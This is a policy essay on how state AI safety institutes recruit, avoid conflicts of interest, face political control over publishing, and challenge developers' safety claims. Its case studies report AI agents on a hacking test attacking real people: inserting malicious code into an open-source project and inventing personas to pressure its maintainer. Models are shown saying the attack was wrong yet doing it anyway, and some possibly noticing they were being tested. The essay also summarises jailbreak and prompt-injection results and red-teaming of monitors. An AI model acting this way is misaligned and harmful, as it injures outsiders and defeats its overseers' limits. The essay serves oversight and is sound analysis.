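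This lets the government pay specialists more without raising anyone else's salary. It also saves money on pensions, because UK AISI contributes nothing on the allowance. If it contributed on the full £145,000, it would pay about £42,000 a year, almost twice what it pays now. The drawback for staff is that a minister looking for savings could probably cut an allowance more easily than a salary.

Higher pay does not solve problems with security clearance. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. However, many clearances require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but a researcher who moves from California may have to wait two years before working on classified questions.

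A secondment lets an institute borrow someone it could not afford to hire. The researcher keeps their contract with their usual employer, works at the institute for an agreed period and then goes back. The employer often still pays the salary, and the government may refund some or all of it. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, but not from companies.

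That exclusion is sensible for anyone who will test models. A secondee from a developer would know how companies currently build and protect their models, but would also know that they were going back to their employer. An institute that accepted secondees could have them build tools and keep them away from tests of any developer's models.

A fellowship funds a named researcher to stay at a university, usually for several years, and often includes money for a small team. The university still sets the salary, so a fellowship offers security and freedom more than high pay. A funder that wanted to compete with developers on pay could add a personal supplement, as UK AISI does with its allowance.

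In a joint post, a researcher divides their time between a university and an institute, and each pays its share of the salary. Yarin Gal, a former research director at UK AISI, is also a professor at Oxford. A researcher in a joint post already has a job to go to after the institute that isn't at a developer, which probably does more for their independence than a pay rise would. But a professor can't set aside lectures and students whenever a new model arrives, and students can't put classified results in a thesis.

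### Where researchers go

The share of new AI PhDs who join companies rose to 71% in 2022, part of a wider movement out of universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) calls this movement well documented and gives computing power as one simple reason. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. If researchers leave mainly for better equipment, paying them more to stay will achieve little unless universities can also offer computing power and access to models.

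These figures cover AI research in general. They do not show how many safety researchers have moved or whether those who did became less critical of their new employers.

There seems to be no public count of where state institutes' staff come from or where they go. The best-known cases involve senior people, who may not be typical. UK AISI has hired from Google DeepMind, universities and the intelligence services. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), but replaced him before he had finished joining.

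Each year, an institute could publish how many staff left and where they went, at almost no cost. If 10 of the 15 people who left had joined companies whose models the institute tests, readers would have reason to re-examine the reports those 10 worked on.

### Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and then at DeepMind before joining UK AISI in April 2024, and he later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. He had also felt uneasy in companies, where safety work can also speed up AI development. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought UK AISI was the better choice.

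He described the job in *Reflections on AISI* when he announced in May 2026 that he was leaving. He most valued how directly research could affect policy. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 80% advising most of the institute's research teams. He also found that good results won the institute more freedom from normal government procedures.

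Some of UK AISI's research was ahead of company practice. When the institute began to study AI control, no developer had control safeguards in place, so its staff had to simulate them and then attack the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind.

Irving also changed his mind about where safety research belongs. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the work he cared about was better suited to a developer, which can run larger experiments and has deeper access to models. He has since called this "a bad take". He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the strongest models. But he now believes that companies pursue a narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations might find the approaches that work.

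He said he was leaving for family reasons and wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He remained an adviser to UK AISI and invited experienced researchers to apply for his job.

Irving then founded Resolution, originally called Sequent, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of UK AISI's alignment team and several people from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how models learn. More members of the alignment team joined later. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to use AI heavily in its research. It is looking for theoretical reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them.

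The founders considered joining a developer, which would have given them access to models, better security and a view of how companies train models. They gave two reasons for staying out. Their research might show that alignment is harder than companies assume, and they thought it would be easier to say so loudly from outside ("We might need to yell"). They also feared that urgent company work would draw them away from unusual ideas, even if an employer had promised them the freedom to pursue them.

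Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

#### What the move cost

Irving announced his departure three months after UK AISI announced plans for a second round of the Alignment Project, and members of the team that ran the project left for Resolution. It is unclear whether the departures led UK AISI to drop the second round, whether dropping it encouraged people to leave, or whether the two were unrelated.

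Irving's move looks like a success if the state is seen as a training ground. He had spent years at AI developers, and after two years in government he chose a non-profit, Resolution, over going back. Resolution intends to publish most of its work quickly, unless it could help someone do harm. But Irving joined the government with about ten years of experience, so "training" exaggerates its part. Working there seems to have done more to change his view of what was possible outside companies.

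This looks worse for the UK government. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley, has no minister to advise, and will have to persuade each developer to give it access. Its founders accept that companies may refuse to share their strongest models with a group that has not spent heavily on security. UK AISI has kept some related expertise. In September it was hiring for the Control Red Team, which tries to defeat monitoring systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But that work differs from alignment theory, and the people best qualified to rebuild the alignment team can earn far more elsewhere.

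Independent research as a whole probably lost little and may have gained, since Resolution has more money for alignment theory than UK AISI was likely to spend on it. Britain lost people who could tell a minister at short notice whether a company's alignment plan made sense. Its ability to test particular models suffered less, because other teams do most of that testing.

### Relying on one funder

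Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation. A research council would struggle to award even £200,000 that quickly. The grant is twice UK AISI's planned budget for the year.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. The conditions on the $52 million do not depend on what Resolution finds, and they are reasonable for an organisation that does not yet have most of its staff. The greater risk is that Coefficient Giving changes its strategy. If Resolution had 60 staff paid an average of $350,000, salaries alone would cost $21 million a year, more than half the cost of the Alignment Project's whole first round. Few other funders could take over that cost at short notice.

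FAR.AI, another non-profit in Berkeley, has spread this risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and argues that having several makes the organisation more resilient. FAR.AI therefore depends less on any single donor than Resolution does, but one of the five, the AI Safety Fund, is supported by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

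Resolution could face the same trade-off. Its founders hope that the OpenAI Foundation and people who made money from Anthropic's listing will soon give much more to AI safety. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If a foundation kept its wealth in those shares, a finding that badly damaged Anthropic would also reduce what the foundation could give.

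A government could partly protect such a non-profit against losing its main donor by paying a fifth of its core costs for five years. The money would keep the most important staff employed while the non-profit looked for another donor.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

Researchers hired from AI developers know things that an institute cannot easily learn any other way. They may also own shares in their old employer or hope to return to it.

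The strictest rule on shares requires recruits to sell them before they start. While Anthropic was a private company, this could have forced recruits to give up a fortune or turn down the job. Now that the shares trade publicly, staff can sell once any post-listing restrictions expire, so the rule should put off fewer people. A large tax bill might still deter recruits. The US government lets some officials who must sell shares postpone the tax if they reinvest in broad funds or government bonds, and other countries could copy this. Recruits whose shares have not vested may only need to start a few months later.

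A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, is a weaker solution. A researcher who put $10 million of Anthropic shares into one would know they were there until the manager sold them.

Recusal can seriously restrict an institution even when it is a small burden for the recruit, as ARIA found when its chair, Matt Clifford, joined Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, told Parliament that officials learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. After Clifford resigned, they added more for his last two months. He had to take no part in any decision, including on funding, that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA had to report to the ministry every fortnight and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic before he left. The ban was prudent, but it delayed any ARIA programme that needed such a partnership.

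McDonald did not answer the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's question about when recusal is not enough, though he asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

Recusal is easier for a researcher than for a chair. UK AISI could keep a recruit from Anthropic off tests of Anthropic's models for a year and have her test Google's instead. Those tests of Anthropic's models would then go without her knowledge of its safeguards, which may be why UK AISI wanted her. She would also need to sell her Anthropic shares first, because a damaging report on Google could raise their value.

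Waiting periods apply when people leave. In comments reported by The Next Web, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position later. A departing researcher might also know which tests a model from the new employer's rival had failed.

A six-month wait would give some of this knowledge time to go out of date. If the wait were unpaid, a researcher moving from UK AISI to Anthropic's London office would lose at least £130,000 in salary. Many good candidates would refuse to join UK AISI for that reason, especially those with the best offers elsewhere. Paying leavers during the wait would cost the government up to £72,500 each. For ten leavers a year, that is up to £725,000, or about 1.2% of UK AISI's planned budget, which seems a fair price for a rule that doesn't deter candidates.

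Waiting periods don't cover the months before someone resigns, when the hope of a job with a developer is most likely to soften a report on its models. An institute can ask staff to tell a manager as soon as they start discussing a job with a developer, and then take them off work on that developer's models. This puts off almost no applicants, but it relies on staff admitting that they may leave. They are more likely to do so if the institute moves them to equally interesting work.

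## Protecting the choice of questions and the right to publish

Rules on shares and job offers help protect findings from company influence, but they don't stop a government from suppressing research it has paid for.

### How a government can steer or silence research

A minister may be able to influence research without giving any orders, by choosing the right director. The director decides which studies go ahead and when a draft is ready, and has good reason to guess what the minister would prefer if the minister can dismiss them at any time.

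Changing an institute's mandate is more open than cutting its budget. When UK AISI stopped concentrating on bias, the minister announced the new focus publicly and explained it in a letter. The motive for a budget cut is harder to see, because a minister can always say that money is short. An institute funded one year at a time may have to ask for more money within weeks of publishing something unwelcome.

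Classification restricts access to information that officials think would damage national security if released. Staff who disclose this information can lose their clearance and may face prosecution. A report that draws on classified test questions often becomes classified too, even if its main finding is a single percentage. President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred American officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily check whether officials follow this rule because they cannot read the classified documents.

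Governments can also require approval before publication. A good reviewer catches mistakes and removes details that would help an attacker. But a reviewer without a deadline can stop a report by not replying, and the researchers then have no refusal to challenge.

### Political control of CAISSI in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has used or threatened to use most of these methods on CAISSI. In February 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) relayed reports that the government was about to dismiss up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at NIST, CAISSI's parent agency. The plan targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year. That included most of CAISSI's staff because the institute was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks earlier that she was leaving. The institute survived the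 change of administration, as MeriTalk notes, but with a new name and mission statement.

In June 2025, "standards and innovation" replaced "safety" in the center's name. Mitchell quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. In its AI Action Plan, the administration then told the center to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate". When NIST announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Lutnick said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". The evaluation may have been sound, but his enthusiasm gives readers reason to wonder whether a less flattering one would have been published.

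#### Two directors in three months

Accounts of Collin Burns's removal in April 2026 differ. The Commerce Department says it chose someone else while he was still joining. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign. A government could reasonably worry about a former Anthropic researcher overseeing tests of Anthropic's models, but the department presumably knew where he had worked when it chose him.

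His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, which Mitchell quotes, called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the department gave no further details about why he left. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

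#### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, between Burns's removal and Fall's resignation, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing described earlier. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to fall under the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, is only one of several bodies that the agencies in charge must consult. Those agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for publication, but it does not forbid CAISSI to publish.

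A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISSI was to continue testing models for the government.

Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, at the end of June. He accepted that the government needs to protect critical systems and asked it to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued mainly that published findings help American researchers and warn companies about unsafe Chinese models, and did not argue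 that the public needs a check on American developers.

Despite the halt, the US center and UK AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor of the American developers. It is the only model assessment known to have appeared after the instruction. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's scores and compares them with those of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it does not name. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or UK AISI's involvement may have made publication easier.

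In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain the changes of director and the block on reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship. In CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The Kimi K3 assessment included no such results, but this is weak evidence of a ban on publishing them, because the assessment covered only hacking and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run.

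#### Closer to the White House

In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), reports that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he told it to stop publishing.

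The Associated Press relied on two former officials for its 8 November report, carried by ABC News, that CAISSI was informally reporting to a White House office. Some people argue that this arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and they may be right, since other agencies had made important decisions without the center. But a direct line to the president helps only the president learn of a dangerous fault, and the center was still not publishing its model assessments.

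CAISSI still publishes guidance on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with AI's help (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Researchers elsewhere could use good guidance to test a developer's claims and publish the results themselves, if they have access to the model.

There is no public evidence that officials suppressed a particular finding to protect a company. Deference to industry is an incomplete explanation, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A government that dislikes one developer could also suppress a favourable report on that developer's models. Readers need protection from that too, because they can learn little from a critical report if a favourable one could never have been published.

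### Which results are dangerous to publish

The government's security concerns are real. NIST said in May that developers frequently give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements support testing in classified settings. A full report on such a test could contain working attack code, or show which steps in making a pathogen the model gets right. Developers would hesitate to hand over these models if they expected such details to leak. A short pause while agencies agreed on rules would have been sensible.

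A pause this long and this broad is harder to defend. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified process, but CAISSI had not resumed its reports on American models by November. The reported instruction also applied to model reviews in general, although the classified process covers only hacking ability.

A better rule would base the decision to publish on what a reader could do with the information. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and a software flaw that a model has discovered is dangerous until users have installed the fix. The correct answers to questions about nerve agents may never be safe to release. An institute can delay publishing the prompt and the flaw, and keep the answers secret, while still reporting whether the safeguards worked.

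Many other results are almost useless to an attacker. Learning that the coding model in the earlier example falsely reports success about once in 5,000 tasks would not help a criminal, but it would matter to every company that relies on the model. The same is true of most findings about bias, censorship or flattery. An institute can usually publish the name of the model, the claim it tested and the overall result even when it has to withhold the questions.

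Hacking scores are a harder case because criminals can use them to choose a model. Yet the joint assessment stated that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. The assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for letting anyone download the model. If that was safe to publish, similar facts about a closed American model should usually be safe too, because its developer can block abusive accounts. The best reply is that the American models were much more capable, completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 17 for Kimi K3. That gap might justify delaying publication for a few weeks while companies strengthen their defences, but not withholding the result indefinitely.

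Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the testing is any good. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the classified process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that is tracking the order. The remaining staff may do the work well, but the public cannot check. In an August letter about the export controls on Anthropic's models, quoted by CyberScoop, senators accepted that the concerns might be real but warned that even justified decisions can do harm if they are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

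### Protections compared

The table shows which of six common protections the two state institutes and the main British and American research funders have.

| Protection | UK AISI | CAISSI | UKRI | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | No | No | Yes, since 2017 | Yes, since 1950 |
| Fixed-term head | None in law | None in law; acting head since July 2026 | Usually appointed for a set term | Six years, but the president can dismiss |
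| Multi-year money | Planned to 2029-30, though the ministry can move it | Mostly annual | Planned to 2029-30 | Annual |
| Publication deadline | None announced | None announced | None for most research | None for most research |
| Outside scientific board | None with legal powers | None of its own | Yes, appointed by ministers | Yes, but the White House dismissed every member in April 2026 |
| Grants held by universities | For outside projects only | Own staff do the testing | Yes | Yes |

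A founding statute makes an institute harder to close and its duties harder to drop. But the legislature can still underfund the institute, and a statute that lets the government decide whether findings are published protects the institute's existence more than its freedom to publish.

A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made such limits less reliable in the United States. If a government appoints a loyal but incompetent director, a fixed term can also prevent its successor from replacing that person for years. A term of four or five years that starts midway between elections would reduce this problem in countries with fixed election dates.

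The NSF case shows that a board may offer little protection. By law, NSF's board members serve six-year terms and help set the agency's policies. The White House dismissed all of them on a Friday in April 2026 and gave no reason until the following Monday. According to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026), this left the agency with no board, director or deputy director. A board would be harder to remove if scientific academies appointed some of its members, though a determined government could still ignore its advice.

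Multi-year funding helps researchers plan and makes it slower for a government to punish them by cutting it. But the money is safest once the government has paid it out, as with a grant that a university already holds.

Grants held by universities also protect publication. In the United States, a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, made it federal policy to keep the results of basic university research as unrestricted as possible, and to use classification where national security requires secrecy. In British law, the Haldane principle protects the choice of individual proposals but not the right to publish. Neither protection stops a government from ending grants, as NSF's cancellations in 2025 showed.

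#### A publication deadline

A deadline would have been the most direct protection against the June instruction. Britain's rules for government social research already require publication within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version of a report, but officials can postpone the deadline by delaying that agreement. For tests of AI models, the deadline should be counted from the day the public can first use the model, because nobody in government controls that date.

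Suppose the law gave an institute 90 days from that date to publish the model's name, the claims it tested and the main results. An official could withhold only the dangerous details, and would have to sign a written reason for doing so. The restriction would expire after six months unless renewed. Legislators with security clearance could read the full report, and the institute would publish the number of reports it had withheld. A minister could still keep a nerve-agent question secret, but could no longer stop all reports with one unpublished instruction.

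The main objection is that developers might share less if they knew the results would be published. This is a serious risk for UK AISI, which has no legal power to demand a model and might well lose some early access if it had to publish by a deadline. But the institute could limit the duty to findings about claims that the developer has made publicly, since a company that advertises its model's safety has little ground to complain when someone publishes a test of that claim. For other findings, the institute could agree to a longer delay.

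### What the American bills would change

Congress had tried to write the center's duties into law before the AI Security and Innovation Act. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* covers a similar bill from September 2024, which never became law. The House Science Committee approved the new bill 29 to 0 in June 2026, after adding research on explaining how models reach their answers and on AI systems that carry out AI research.

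Money was the main dispute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on hiring technical experts. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) sets that limit at 15 people hired outside the usual federal rules on recruitment and pay.

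This text would require the Commerce Department to maintain the center within NIST. The director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director could also evaluate any AI system they considered relevant, which would give the center considerable freedom to choose its questions. These provisions would address the center's exclusion from meetings and make it harder for a minister to narrow its work.

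The bill's provisions would not have prevented the events of April and June 2026. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to. If the director received another instruction to stop, they could reply that the law leaves the decision to them, but the government could then replace them. The bill would also expire after five years, so the center would need another vote to keep its legal basis.

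The draft Great American AI Act would have expanded the center's role by having it certify the organisations that audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would have exposed the center to the same political pressure over accreditation that the Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would face.

The confidentiality clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act may matter most to whether the center can credibly contradict a developer. It would bar the center from publishing, without the developer's consent, any information the developer had supplied for the center's work. Suppose a company told the center privately that its safeguards block all help with chemical weapons, and a test showed that they don't. The center could probably publish its own result, but it would need the company's permission to reveal the claim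 that the result contradicts. The company might even argue that the model itself is information it supplied, and that the test result reveals something about the model. Congress could settle that argument by stating in the bill that the results of the center's own tests are not the developer's information.

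## Cases in which independent research contradicted a developer

In 2025 and 2026, several outside teams published findings that conflicted with a developer's account of its models. Their access ranged from a model's full private reasoning to public data alone.

### UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 UK AISI was running a routine hacking test, in which a model has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then discovered that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

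UK AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. Nine in 43 is about 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

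UK AISI was partly at fault. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed.

#### The explanation in dispute

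Anthropic had already attributed similar behaviour to a misconfigured test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after an outside evaluator's test environment had connected them to the internet by mistake. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism of the company's letter to Congress, which had presented such incidents as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from what it had said in the letter.

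UK AISI's work tests the same kind of explanation that the letter gave, that the model attacked real people because it mistook them for part of the exercise. It does not directly refute the letter, which was about Anthropic's own incidents.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI tested this. When a long task fills a model's working memory, software replaces the record of the task with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added facts to the summary from just before the attack, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

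When asked after about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 added facts. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any rate in that range would be worrying. Honest confusion does not explain this well, because the model could give the right answer when asked.

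Five of the six other models in this experiment showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, most of them to a lesser extent. In a second experiment, the researchers tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

Three of those four were newer Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why these models did well. They may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their results cannot show that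 the training worked, but they do not conclude that it failed. That is probably the right conclusion, though it contradicts Anthropic less strongly than a finding of failure would.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is harder to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that the results it was given were fabricated. The model may behave differently on the real internet.

#### Access, money and Anthropic's response

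British taxpayers paid for the investigation through the science ministry. UK AISI's most important access was to the models' full reasoning. Without it, UK AISI could have shown that Mythos 5 attacked a real person, but not how the model's reasoning led to the attack. In one common example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files.

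UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The investigation mentions no right for Anthropic to block publication. UK AISI had also run the original test, so Anthropic could not have hidden the incident from it. Anthropic could still have refused to share the reasoning, and it could give UK AISI less access to a later model.

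Anthropic's first response was mild, saying that the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). On 23 October, the day UK AISI published its investigation, Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which it confirmed the nine runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

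The main facts are hard to doubt because UK AISI and the company agree on them, though their findings are not fully independent, since the two teams shared and discussed them as they worked. UK AISI also had a stake in the conclusions. Its own test had exposed the public to a model, and the more the model's behaviour was at fault, the less blame UK AISI would bear. It was therefore right to give METR the transcripts for a separate review.

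### METR and Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic split the argument into eight claims. One was that the models probably lack strong abilities they could hide from testers. Another was that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly because of how Anthropic trains and tests its models. A third was that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

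METR's review appeared in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

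Both sides concluded that the models were safe, but they gave different reasons, which affect how long the conclusion will hold. If the models were safe because Anthropic had trained them well, the next model might be safe for the same reason, whereas a lack of capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve.

METR is a non-profit funded by donations, not a state body. In 2024 donors brought together by the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, committed about $17 million to it. METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them.

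For the October review, METR relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report and had no wider access to the company. Even this limited access was useful, because the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples gave the reviewers the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A university team with only the published report would not have seen them.

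Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. This speaks well of Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers would have written something harsher without the veto.

#### The November reviews

METR and Anthropic changed the terms for two further pieces of work, which METR published on 5 November. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement that gave six METR staff nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis that METR publishes under this arrangement.

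The first piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the part of the August report about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is the more direct of the two disagreements, because a threshold is meant to prompt preparations before the danger arrives, and a company that misses it may prepare too late.

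Anthropic could still remove non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers.

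That reason is plausible, since a competitor would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But although METR probably knew more in November than any outsider had known before about how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, its readers could check less of it. They have to trust METR, much as they have to trust UK AISI when it uses classified questions. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

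It is too early to know what Anthropic will change in response, but an earlier exchange is mildly encouraging. When METR (2026) reviewed the same part of the February risk report in May, it published both an original and an updated version of its review, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### CAISSI and DeepSeek

In September 2025 NIST published the best-known critical evaluation by the American institute, CAISI, which tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). Earlier that month, DeepSeek had written in *Nature* that R1's built-in safety was moderate and comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that safety was better still when a separate risk control system screened the model's exchanges.

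CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on its own servers. When testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions they came across while working for a user. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, finding that one American model matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

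These findings don't directly refute what DeepSeek wrote, because CAISI compared the models with American ones newer than GPT-4o and tested them without the risk control system. But anyone who downloads the weights also gets the model without that system, so the test fairly reflected how many people use it.

American taxpayers funded the evaluation. DeepSeek could not have prevented its publication, because it had already released the weights, and it does not appear to have replied in public. The Commerce Secretary's triumphant remarks about the result are a reason to suspect CAISI of bias, but readers don't have to settle that question, because any competent team can download the same models and run similar tests.

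#### Has CAISSI criticised an American company?

The nearest equivalent is a set of tests that CAISI published in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The testers used hidden instructions to try to turn agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against their users. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack they developed succeeded 81% of the time.

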